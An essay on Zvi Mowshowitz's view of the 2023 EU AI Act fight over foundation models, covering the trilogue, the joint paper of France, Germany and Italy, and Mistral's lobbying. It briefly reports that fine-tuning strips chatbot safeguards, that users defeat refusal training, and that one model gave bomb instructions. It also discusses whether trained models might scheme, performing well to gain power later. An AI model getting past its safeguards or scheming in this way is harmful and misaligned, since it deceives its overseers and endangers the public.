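# Zvi Mowshowitz on the December 2023 EU AI Act agreement

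## The AI Act negotiations of autumn 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on its substance late on 8 December 2023. In the month before the agreement, a dispute over foundation models nearly caused the whole law to fail. These are large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that developers train on broad data and that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Parliament wanted the law to put duties on the companies that make them, but France, Germany and Italy opposed this.

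Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer, followed the dispute in his long weekly online roundup of AI news, where he quotes and comments on announcements, papers and arguments. He thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, so he cared most about how the Act treated the most capable models.

### A law about uses

The Commission built the Act around what people do with AI. The law bans a few uses, including social scoring (rating people by their conduct) and systems that exploit vulnerable people. It allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses, in fields such as policing, border control and critical infrastructure, if providers manage the risks and submit to oversight. Some other uses carry light duties, such as telling people that a system is reading their emotions, but most AI systems carry none. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* calls this a "horizontal, risk-based approach". "Horizontal"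 means that one law covers every sector.

Sorting systems this way works only if somebody can say what each system is for. Software for screening job applicants has an obvious purpose, but one customer may use GPT-4 to write verse and another to build a hiring tool, and OpenAI cannot know which when it releases the model. The firm that builds the hiring tool knows the use but lacks OpenAI's knowledge of how the model works and what went into it. Lawmakers therefore had to decide how much of the regulatory burden to place on each company. The success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, turned this technical question into a political one.

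Parliament and the Council had to negotiate the AI Act in a trilogue. In EU lawmaking, the Commission drafts a proposal, and then Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the governments of the 27 member states, each adopt a position. In the trilogue, a small group of negotiators from both meets in private, with the Commission present, to agree on a single text, which both institutions must then approve. Officials do the drafting in "technical" meetings between these political ones. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the government holding it negotiates for all of them. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023. The presidency can offer only what the other governments have authorised, and it asks their ambassadors for a mandate before each round. A few large states can therefore stop a trilogue even though they don't take part in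 it.

### An exemption written and withdrawn

The first proposal for dealing with general-purpose AI in the Act was to exempt it. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), with a new Article 52a. It would treat general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so that selling or using one "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. The think tank Open Future, in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), quoted the text's examples, which were fairly modest and included speech recognition, question answering and translation. It understood the exemption to end where someone combined such a system with a high-risk application.

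The exemption for general-purpose systems lasted less than six months. On 13 May 2022 the French presidency proposed to delete Article 52a and to cover general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, with some of the Act's duties applying to their providers, as Open Future recorded in *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted on the episode, dated the removal to July 2022, two months after the French text. France, which later led the resistance to rules for foundation models, had therefore ended the earlier exemption. The proposal may not reflect what the French government itself wanted, since a presidency drafts what it thinks a majority will accept.

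In September 2022, the Czech presidency kept general-purpose AI in the law but left the Commission to specify the duties later. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Parliament went further in the text it voted for on 14 June 2023, which put requirements on foundation models directly into the law. These requirements applied to the model itself, before anyone had built a product on it.

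The trilogues began the same day. Spain's presidency summarised their progress in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the ambassadors dated 17 October. Negotiators had settled some of the easier parts at the July meeting, but at another on 2 and 3 October they had failed to agree on which uses were high-risk. For the 24 October meeting, the presidency had sketched a tiered approach to foundation models, with light duties for all of them and stricter ones for the most capable.

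Under the sketch, every developer would document its model and the training, evaluate the model against standard benchmarks, and give the firms building on it enough information and access to test it themselves. The developer of a "very capable" model would also have to let approved outsiders probe the model for weaknesses (red-teaming), run a system for assessing and reducing risks, and undergo independent audits of its compliance. The amount of computation used in training would be an initial indicator of which models were "very capable". Spain also proposed extra duties for general-purpose products with very large audiences, provisionally 10,000 business users or 45 million individuals. An AI Office inside the Commission would enforce the rules and could, as a last resort, suspend a model.

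By early November Parliament and the Spanish presidency were both working from this plan, on which their negotiators had reached an understanding in October. The member states had not approved it, so Spain did not yet have the authority to agree to it. Spain had asked the ambassadors only for "early feedback" on a description without legal wording, and planned to seek a mandate before the next political trilogue, on 6 December.

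### The objections of 9 November

National officials withdrew their support on Thursday 9 November, at the Council's working party on telecommunications, which goes through the draft line by line. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, from Tech Policy Press, reports that several of them spoke there against any plan to regulate foundation models. The next day Parliament's representatives arrived for a technical trilogue on that subject, found that the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, and left together, as Table.Media reported in *AI Act* (2023) the following Monday.

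Later accounts often confuse the two meetings. Tech Policy Press placed the walkout at the meeting of the 9th, while *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, placed the objections on the 10th. Table.Media's report is the closest to the events, and a participant's account supports its date for the walkout. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP for *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that on the Friday, as Parliament's side left the room, he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

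France led the objectors, with support from Germany and Italy. They said they were worried about domestic developers, above all the French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. Within the week, Mowshowitz called the idea of regulating applications but not models "madness".

The three governments mattered because of how the Council votes. A text needs the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more state to block a text. On 21 November, Table.Media concluded in a second report, *AI Act* (2023), that no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models was in sight.

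### The joint paper

By then Italy, France and Germany had put their position in writing in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). This was a "non-paper", an unofficial document that governments circulate to influence a negotiation. It is dated 18 November, and the press had it that weekend. The three countries argued that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risk lies in what people do with a system. They explicitly rejected a two-tier approach. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", building on principles that the G7 countries had been drawing up.

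The mandatory part was a model card for each foundation model, in which the developer would describe such things as the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could help write the guidelines and check how developers applied them. Companies would be able to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. If, after an observation period, developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting the breaches, the EU "could" set up a system of sanctions, once it had analysed the failures and assessed the likely impact.

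German ministers defended the plan on competitive grounds. The digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that a place in the "top AI league" depended on regulating "the applications and not the technology" (Euronews, *EU AI Act*, 2023). The three governments also wanted the code to bind small providers as well as large ones. They argued that exempting smaller European companies might seem to help them but would make them lose their customers' trust.

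The three governments' proposal provided for a supervisory body and possible penalties, so Jascha Bareis overstated its weakness in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) by dismissing it as lofty principles with no external check and no way to punish a breach. But almost every verb in the enforcement passage is conditional. The body "could" check the model cards, and sanctions "could" follow after a delay of unstated length and a further study. A developer that published a thin model card would have faced only publicity for some time, and no model, however capable, would have been treated more strictly than any other. Meyer explained in *Fortune*'s *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) that, under the proposal, the Act's stricter rules could reach ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model underneath.

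Parliament refused. "This is a declaration of war," one of its officials told Euractiv (2023), the Brussels news site that had first reported the revolt. Voss was more measured, but his response was perhaps more telling because he belonged to the centre-right and was not naturally hostile to industry. He wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". Digital Watch reported that Parliament would accept codes of practice only as a complement to binding transparency rules for all foundation models.

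The Commission drafted a compromise between the two sides, which the presidency sent to the ambassadors on 28 November in another note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term kept in the final Act. Despite the joint paper, it also kept two tiers, with the upper one now for models "with systemic risk". In return, the three governments got many of the mechanisms they wanted. Developers could show that they complied by following an approved code of practice, and, according to a footnote, the text would mention model cards. The presidency also asked whether governments could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk. Meyer, writing on 27 November, called the Commission's version "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament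 wanted, and thought it quite likely that the talks would slip into 2024.

### The deadline and the deal

A delay of a few weeks would have endangered the Act because voters were to elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and a new Commission would follow. After a political agreement, officials would still need months to finish the text, and Parliament and the Council would both have to vote on it before Parliament broke up for the campaign. Spain's presidency of the Council also ended on 31 December. In mid-November CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, passed on a warning from an EU source that the whole Act could fall if nobody found a solution for foundation models. The danger was more political than legal, since a new Parliament may take up the unfinished business of the old one. But it would have done so with different negotiators and a different Commission, and with three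 of the largest governments already on record against a central part of the bill. Those who wanted no rules for models could wait longer than those who wanted the rest of the Act, and this gave the objectors leverage well beyond the few articles in dispute.

The last trilogue opened on Wednesday 6 December with a session that ran for 22 hours, according to an Associated Press story published in the Daily Times as *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules*. Foundation models, which had stalled the negotiations in November, were among the first issues settled. The German Marshall Fund noted reports of an agreement on them after the first day, with training compute as the dividing line between tiers. As the session ended, Euractiv's reporter Luca Bertuzzi described "strong disagreement" over law enforcement's use of AI, and the negotiators left that chapter and the exemption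 for national security unresolved.

Negotiations resumed on Friday 8 December. Just before midnight Thierry Breton, the European commissioner in charge of the AI Act, announced the outcome in a tweet that began "Deal!", and Parliament and the Council confirmed a provisional agreement. Officials still had to settle much of the exact wording, and neither institution had yet voted on the agreement.

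## His argument against exempting foundation models

Mowshowitz made his fullest case in mid-November 2023, about three weeks before the deal and within days of the walkout by Parliament's negotiators. With no draft to analyse, he relied on press reports that France and Germany would not accept any rules for foundation models. He reasoned from how the technology behaves and what companies tend to do when a law burdens one activity but not another, and he offered no data from earlier regulation.

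He thought the tiered approach was "obviously what one should do", and said one could reasonably want the law to require little or nothing of models at GPT-4's level. He wrote elsewhere in the same roundup that "the whole point" was to regulate the development of more capable models in future. He cared much more about whether the law could regulate those models at all than about how heavy the duties should be in 2023.

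### What rules on uses cannot reach

Opponents of rules for models usually said that the law should regulate applications instead. Mowshowitz replied that "the model is and implies the application". A company may sell a model as a homework helper, but a user who gets past the company's safeguards can have the model do anything else it learned to do.

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users find wordings that defeat the training, and Mowshowitz wrote that nobody knew how to prevent this even in existing systems. He pointed to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which showed that further training on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed model. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, also notes that there are many ways around such safeguards.

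The developer of a closed model can at least watch what customers do and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, because anyone who has the file can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Mowshowitz gave the example of Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific papers. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days of criticism, but anyone could still download the model a year later. Meta asked researchers to apply for access to its next model, Llama, but copies soon appeared on file-sharing networks. A ban on harmful uses still lets the police pursue an offender they can identify, but nobody can stop the use itself.

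How much this matters depends on how good open models are. In November 2023 they were well behind the frontier, and Mowshowitz called Mistral's "highly mediocre". In June 2026 CEPS (2026), another Brussels think tank, described a six-month gap between a new frontier capability and its open-source equivalent. If that is right, safeguards on a closed model hold back a dangerous capability for only six months, though defenders can use that time to prepare.

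Mowshowitz also had a more speculative reason, which was that a model might come to pursue its own goals. The purpose for which a company deployed it would then not limit what it did, and the harm could begin on the developer's own computers, before there was any application to regulate. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In the same roundup, Mowshowitz discussed a report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that a goal-directed model somewhat more able than humans, trained by standard methods, would perform well in training partly to gain power later. Mowshowitz could not see why the figure was not 99 per cent. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, doubted that training would produce or preserve such hidden aims at all, and he granted that hers was the right kind of scepticism. His point about safeguards does not depend on which of them is right.

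### Incentives and costs

Mowshowitz also argued that an Act that covered uses but exempted models would lead developers to concentrate on "exactly the most dangerous thing and method" to escape the burden. A firm could avoid the high-risk duties that apply to a narrow medical tool by training a larger general model instead.

This is the weakest of his premises. A model earns most of its money through products built on it. In Europe those products would still have had to meet the Act's requirements, and expensive rules for applications also shrink the market for models. The leading laboratories sell worldwide, so an exemption in one market would have been a small part of their reasons for training larger models. Mowshowitz gave no example of a firm that had made such a choice.

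The exemption would more plausibly have moved costs from one company to another. Mowshowitz discussed this two weeks later, drawing on an article by Jaan Tallinn and Risto Uuk. European start-ups would have had to prove their products were safe, using information that the developers of the underlying models had no duty to give them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also objected that government rules would fall mainly on everyday uses and smaller businesses, while a handful of large companies regulated themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the European Digital SME Alliance had made this complaint on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. The objection was awkward for governments that said they were protecting small European firms.

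Mowshowitz's remaining premise was that rules on uses reduce "mundane utility", his phrase for the everyday practical benefits of AI. He did not estimate by how much. Grimm's *Let Europeans use AI* later illustrated what the loss might look like with an imaginary maths teacher who spends a weekend building a tool that sets homework according to each pupil's results in a weekly quiz. Grimm built a version in 20 minutes. Because the tool evaluates learning outcomes, the Act would probably class it as high-risk, and the teacher would need a risk management system, data governance measures and an entry in an EU database. Grimm admits to low confidence about whether the Act applies, and complains partly that working this out takes so much effort. The essay ends by arguing for keeping the rules for the most powerful models and easing or removing many of the rules on uses, which is close to Mowshowitz's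 priorities.

### Three ways the Act could end

With these premises Mowshowitz could compare the outcomes still possible in November.

| Outcome | Safety | Mundane utility |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered rules that reach models | Some gained | Some lost |
| No Act | None gained | None lost |
| Rules on uses, models exempt | "Less than no safety" | Some lost |

Mowshowitz ranked an Act that exempted foundation models last, below no Act at all, because Europeans would give up some of the benefits of AI and also be in slightly more danger than before. He wrote that if this were the only Act available, he would not give in and would accept that the law was "for now dead". Choosing between tiered rules and no Act involved a trade-off between AI's benefits and safety, and he preferred the tiered rules because he thought the danger from advanced AI was so great.

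The economist Robin Hanson had said that anyone who wanted AI regulation, but of a different kind from what the EU and President Biden were planning, "might have been delusional" about politics. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He replied that people fight for the best version they can get, and should prefer no regulation only if the result is worse than none and having none is an option. He judged that even flawed AI regulation was better than none, and that having none was not an option. But he thought an AI Act without rules for models would do net harm, and Euractiv's reporting suggested that the law might well collapse, which would make having no Act a real option. His readiness to let the Act fail was therefore consistent with what he had told Hanson.

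Mowshowitz's ranking counts the Act's bans and its duties for high-risk uses only as drawbacks, and ignores what they were meant to achieve. Somebody whose main worry is unfair hiring software could reasonably prefer an Act that exempted foundation models to no Act at all. Governments could also have passed the weaker law and added rules for models later. Sayeedi (2023), in *Last minute national objections to the EU's AI Act are a mistake*, pointed out that the EU can always amend its legislation. Sayeedi meant this as a reason to regulate models at once and correct mistakes afterwards, but it is an equally good reason to accept the weaker law.

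Mowshowitz also thought the immediate stakes were low. He wrote that Europe had so many other barriers to building competitive AI that he had "little fear" of its companies putting pressure on the leading laboratories in normal circumstances. He worried about a later time when governments might need to pause AI development. The exemption would have mattered more then, because it would have covered American developers selling in Europe as well as Mistral.

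Mowshowitz wrote this before France, Germany and Italy produced their joint paper of 18 November, which proposed codes of conduct and model cards. That plan was a little better than the total exemption he was attacking, because companies building on a model would have learned something about it and the EU could have added sanctions later. "Less than no safety" is too strong for that plan, unless the shift of effort towards large models would have outweighed whatever the codes achieved. Whether the plan was better than no Act depends on whether a small gain in openness outweighs the burden of the rules on uses.

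But the gain would have been very small. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and that many developers already published them, with no outside check on what they wrote. Companies could also ignore a voluntary code, as X, formerly Twitter, had shown by leaving the EU's code on disinformation. And the joint paper rejected a stricter tier for the most capable models, the part of the law Mowshowitz most wanted. He remained opposed, and at the end of November he called the latest version of the plan "even more insane than previously noted".

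### Baptists and bootleggers in reverse

Mowshowitz tried to explain why people who distrusted large technology companies opposed rules that would fall mainly on those companies. He called the alliance against the rules "Baptists and bootleggers in reverse". The original phrase comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, an essay by the American regulatory economist Yandle about businesses that seek protection through regulation. In the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from these laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument, which let the bootleggers support the laws without doing so openly.

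Mowshowitz argued that the same kind of coalition had formed against regulation in the AI Act dispute. Sincere believers in open-source AI, the "anti-Baptists", supplied the principled case. The "anti-bootleggers" were the large companies that trained foundation models and would save money if the law exempted them. They could lobby quietly while their allies presented the exemption as a blow against Big Tech. He counted Meta and IBM among these companies, and accused them of using their support for open source to pretend they were not Big Tech.

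He thought open-source advocates were bound to take this side. If anyone can remove a model's precautions, no open-weight model can satisfy a rule that limits its use or distribution or requires its safeguards to last. Advocates would therefore treat every attempt to impose precautions, tests or limits as an attack on open source.

Some of them did the opposite. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called the absence of binding rules for foundation models "a gross mistake". Open Future, which campaigns for openness online, had published a position paper in July with Creative Commons, Hugging Face, GitHub and two groups that build open models, EleutherAI and LAION. The groups proposed basic duties for every foundation model and additional duties for models that companies with more resources deployed at scale. Mowshowitz supported a similar tiered approach,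 and Open Future saw key elements of the groups' proposal in the Spanish presidency's compromise.

However, the rules these groups accepted mostly required documentation and transparency, which well-run open projects provide anyway. They considered Parliament's full requirements impossible for independent developers to meet. Their upper tier also depended on how widely a company deployed a model, so it might not have covered a very capable open model from a small group. Mowshowitz was wrong that open-source advocates resisted every rule, but their position does not refute his narrower claim that open-weight models cannot meet rules that require lasting control.

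His argument did not depend on the coalition. He complained that almost everyone was discussing which corporations would profit from which rules, "instead of asking what would be good for humans".

### The engine and the programming language

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, put the opposing case most clearly. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November, he called foundation models "the engine behind some AI applications" and said that nobody can regulate an engine "devoid of usage". He also compared them to the programming language C. Criminals write malware in C, and governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks while leaving the language alone. *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024) reproduced part of an interview from that December in which Mensch called the technology neutral,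 "just a mathematical tool".

Mensch's view has considerable merit. The company that builds a medical chatbot knows who will use it and which mistakes would be dangerous, so it can test for them. The developer of the underlying model would have to guess at thousands of uses. Mensch's view also fitted the design of the Act. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) describe a law based on Europe's product safety rules, with later provisions for general-purpose AI that depart from that framework. The officials who objected in November had made much the same point when they called the tiered approach a "regulation in the regulation". Mensch still gave model developers some responsibility, saying in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) that companies like his should give application makers the tools to add safeguards.

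The comparison with C is weaker than it looks because a C compiler carries out what a programmer already knows how to write, whereas a language model can supply the knowledge. Mistral's first model, released that autumn, gave detailed bomb-making instructions that ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused to give. "It was not a mistake," Mensch told Sifted. He thought it safest to build a model that would answer anything and then instruct it in what to refuse. But Mistral had published the weights, so a user who wanted the bomb instructions could run the model without telling it to refuse.

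The Future of Life Institute disputed the engine comparison, arguing that a foundation model is itself a product, since OpenAI charges customers for access to one. It added that choices about data and design affect every application built on the model. A hiring tool will inherit biases from the model's training data whatever the tool's maker does, and a flaw in one model can spread to all the companies that use it. Governments also regulate engines; aviation authorities certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft.

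Mensch's remedy of banning misuse and improving defences works best when each misuse does limited harm. Mowshowitz made a distinction that bears on this in the same roundup, though he was discussing chemical weapons, not Mensch. He agreed with other commentators that press alarm over AI-designed poisons was mostly overblown, since poisons are hard to deliver to many people. A virus or a cyberattack can spread by itself. A society can punish a poisoner afterwards and carry on, but a ban enforced only after someone has released an engineered virus is far less useful.

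Mensch and the governments that backed him also feared for European business. Sayeedi, who opposed them, conceded that Europe already lagged well behind the United States in AI investment and that heavy regulation could entrench the gap. Compliance costs weigh more on a company like Mistral, which had about 20 employees, than on Google. Mowshowitz looked through Mistral's objections for a specific requirement that would cause a specific problem, and found none. The stricter tier was for the most capable models, which were mainly American. He asked how Mistral was going to train a model worth worrying about if it was too small to bear even the lighter duties.

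His dilemma leaves out the company's plan to catch up. If the plan worked, Mistral would enter the stricter tier just as it became competitive, against rivals with far more money for lawyers and auditors. It is unclear from Mistral's later statements how much this would have hurt. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in March 2025 Mensch considered the Act premature but "in a workable state", and said regulation was not Europe's biggest problem. Four months later, Mistral signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

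### If AI stopped improving

Mowshowitz also quoted Rob Bensinger, who shares his fear of advanced AI, on why someone might exempt general-purpose AI. Bensinger was reacting to the 2021 exemption, which he thought "pretty insane", but he could imagine two reasons for it. Someone might think that AI carries little risk and that general systems are the most useful kind, so the law should not regulate them. Or someone might think that the danger lies in specialised systems. On that view, governments should ban an AI built to design biological weapons, but it would make no sense to ban a chatbot merely because people can ask it about them.

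Both positions were easier to hold in 2021, when the Council's examples of general-purpose AI were speech recognition and translation. Mowshowitz conceded that the exemption had been "far less insane" before GPT-4, though still insane. Both positions become harder to hold as general models get better at specialised work, because a capable enough chatbot can do what the weapon-designing system does.

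Much of his own case depends on the same trend. He predicted that "the world ends" if the rules let anyone train any model and "AI abilities do not plateau". He also said he would find the open-source position reasonable if somebody convinced him that AI would remain merely an important class of consumer product. Safeguards would be just as easy to remove from it, but removing them would do less damage. Developers might still favour general models to avoid regulation, but that would hardly matter.

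If AI progress stalled, his preference for tiered rules over no Act would lose most of its justification, because the stricter tier would have little to guard against. His preference for no Act over one that exempted models would depend less on progress, because the rules on uses would still be a burden and he saw no safety benefit in them. But if AI never became more dangerous than today's systems, the harms those rules address, such as unfair hiring or abusive policing, would make up a much larger share of AI's total harm, and it would be much harder for him to defend treating the rules only as a burden.

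## The evidence about Mistral's lobbying

Mowshowitz complained that people were paying too much attention to lobbying, but he made strong claims about it himself. In mid-November 2023 he wrote that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had decided to "lobby heavily" against any restrictions on foundation models, and asked whether a company with "literally 20 employees" was going to sink the whole AI Act. In February 2024, after Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, he called the case for lighter rules a lie. There is good evidence for the first claim, but no one has fully substantiated the second.

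### What Mistral objected to

Mowshowitz took his account of the lobbying from Bertuzzi, who wrote that French and German opposition resulted from "a strong push from their national champions". Bertuzzi did not say how he knew. In its statement, Mistral asked for the same freedom as American firms so that it could catch up. Mowshowitz found no specific problem described in the statement, and he thought this an odd complaint about rules aimed mainly at American firms.

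Cédric O, the co-founder who led Mistral's lobbying, was no more specific. He wrote that the rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the Brussels group Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. In an October interview quoted by VentureBeat, he said that the Act "could kill Mistral" or let the company grow, depending on the Act's final form.

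In May 2026 a French parliamentary inquiry asked O, under oath, which articles caused problems. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he could not remember, and talked about paperwork and lawyers. He had left Mistral two years earlier, so his answer is weak evidence of what the company knew in 2023. He objected in principle that the Act regulates a model based on the computing power used to train it, even if people use the model only to study clouds or find cat videos. He thought this was no problem for a company with as much money as Mistral, but bad for startups.

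Mowshowitz was therefore right that the objection was general. Mistral could have been more precise, because Parliament's text had been public since June. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of articles. But a start-up with 20 employees could hardly have done the same, and a vague objection may still be sincere.

Mistral was also less isolated than Mowshowitz's question about its size implied. O had helped start an open letter against Parliament's rules with the chairman of Airbus and a venture investor, and 150 European companies signed it. Italy joined the objectors, although neither start-up was Italian.

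### From minister to lobbyist

O was treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign, according to the PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research centre. He then advised Macron on digital policy and served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. Eleven months later he co-founded Mistral. He held his shares through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024.

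After he left government, France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in tech companies. The ban was for three years, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) cited reports that his Mistral shares had earned him 23 million euros. This was presumably a paper gain, after a December 2023 funding round that valued the company at about $2 billion. Whether he broke the ban depends on its exact terms.

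PYMNTS quoted the French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly, who told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position in order to weaken the Act. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied that France was a spokesman for private interests and said that preventing conflicts of interest was the High Authority's job. But Electron Libre's *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI* reported that the state had also invested in the company through its public investment bank, which joined Mistral's first two funding rounds and kept the amounts confidential.

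Corporate Europe Observatory also accused O of changing sides. In 2022, as a minister, he had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. O told the 2026 inquiry that his views had not changed at all, and that the provisions he opposed had entered the draft only in September 2023. His date is wrong, because Parliament had voted for rules on foundation models in June 2023. The French presidency had also proposed duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022, the month he left office.

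O's defence is stronger on substance. That French proposal concerned high-risk uses, and he has continued to support rules on uses. He told the inquiry he regretted that the high-risk duties had been postponed. Those duties would apply to his new company, which makes educational AI for children. He could have held that view as both a minister and a lobbyist. But he had a large financial interest in the outcome, and he knew the people who would decide France's position.

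### Access in Paris and Berlin

Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was founded. Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that the week after he said something, he saw "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign of influence over France's position on the Act, but Polu did not mention the Act in the quoted message and did not work for Mistral. O and Mensch also sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI, as did Meta and Google.

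Lobbying in Germany is better documented. Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire government at a cabinet retreat. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, obtained papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate only applications of AI models. The German government adopted the same position.

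The German government could have found the idea of regulating applications rather than technology elsewhere. Microsoft had told the Commission in March 2023, before Mistral existed, that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had made the same argument before it released ChatGPT. The Commission's original proposal also based its rules on how AI is used. Aleph Alpha's access probably made the German government more determined, but the papers do not show that the company changed the government's mind.

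### What the large companies wanted

In a November 2023 investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. A later article by the group gave a lower corporate share for 2023, 78 per cent. Members of the European Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI by mid-October, two-thirds of them with industry, compared with 56 per cent in the previous four years.

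These figures provide little evidence about the November revolt, because national governments started it and the counts cover only Parliament and the Commission. The number of meetings is also a poor measure of influence, since Parliament held far more than the Commission and still voted for binding rules on foundation models. The group argues, however, that lobbying had already softened Parliament's position, noting that two of Parliament's lead negotiators had earlier proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

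Position papers that the group obtained from the Swedish government are more useful. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models not on the market. Google and Microsoft both opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. In October Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. This supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that large companies were working against the rules while their allies presented the fight as one against Big Tech.

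But they did not all want the same thing. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft proposed that the Act cover only "the most capable category of models". This rule would have exempted Mistral but applied to Microsoft's partner OpenAI. In their joint paper, the three governments rejected any special tier for those models, a position closer to Google's than to Microsoft's.

### The partnership with Microsoft

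Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership on 26 February 2024. Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to customers of its Azure cloud service and had invested 15 million euros, about $16 million. Microsoft first told Reuters that it had taken no stake, then explained that the money "would convert into equity in the company's next funding round", as Coulter and Foo reported. Mistral released a new model, Mistral Large, the same day and kept the weights private.

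Mowshowitz guessed that Mistral Large put the company in fourth place among developers. In November he had doubted that so small a firm could train a model worth worrying about, but Mistral had come close to doing so within about three months.

Bertuzzi called the announcement "mind-blowing". He asked whether Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it presented itself as a European champion. "If so", he wrote, the campaign might be "a masterclass in astroturfing", meaning a corporate campaign disguised as an independent one. He added that many people involved in the Act had noticed Big Tech's lobbying on general-purpose AI go quiet near the end, and thought this was because Mistral was doing the "dirty work".

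Zenner wrote that he was confused. The French government and the Commission had told Parliament for weeks that it must cut back the rules on foundation models to protect Europe's few independent champions, or Mistral would have to close its models and work with American companies. Parliament had accepted lighter rules, and Mistral had done both anyway.

Mowshowitz wrote as if the partnership had followed almost at once. He began with a Politico article about Mistral's "victory lap", which he dated "2/13", less than two weeks before the announcement. But POLITICO's *France's Mistral takes victory lap* (2023) is from mid-December. It says that Mistral had released its Mixtral model on Monday, which was 11 December, and mentions a conversation about the Act on Tuesday, the day Robertson's *What's actually happening with Europe's big AI law* (2023) was published. Mowshowitz probably mistyped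 12/13, so the gap was almost eleven weeks.

He also inferred from Mistral's $2 billion valuation that its victory over the regulators could not have been worth much. But Mistral announced the funding round behind that valuation three days after the deal on the Act, so the investors had probably agreed on the price before they knew the outcome.

### "It was a lie. It was an op."

Mowshowitz replied to Zenner's message with "It was a lie. It was an op." He said that "they" had used false claims of national interest to advance corporate interests, and had then "stabbed France and the EU in the back at the first opportunity". Zenner had attributed the claims to the French government and the Commission, but Mowshowitz presumably meant Mistral, since he described France as one of those betrayed.

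The partnership did discredit the argument that Zenner described. Lighter rules had neither kept Mistral independent of American companies nor kept its best model open. Mowshowitz noted that Mistral had begun to turn away from openness before the partnership, when it kept the weights of its previous model private. Members of Parliament who had made concessions to protect an open European alternative had good reason to feel cheated.

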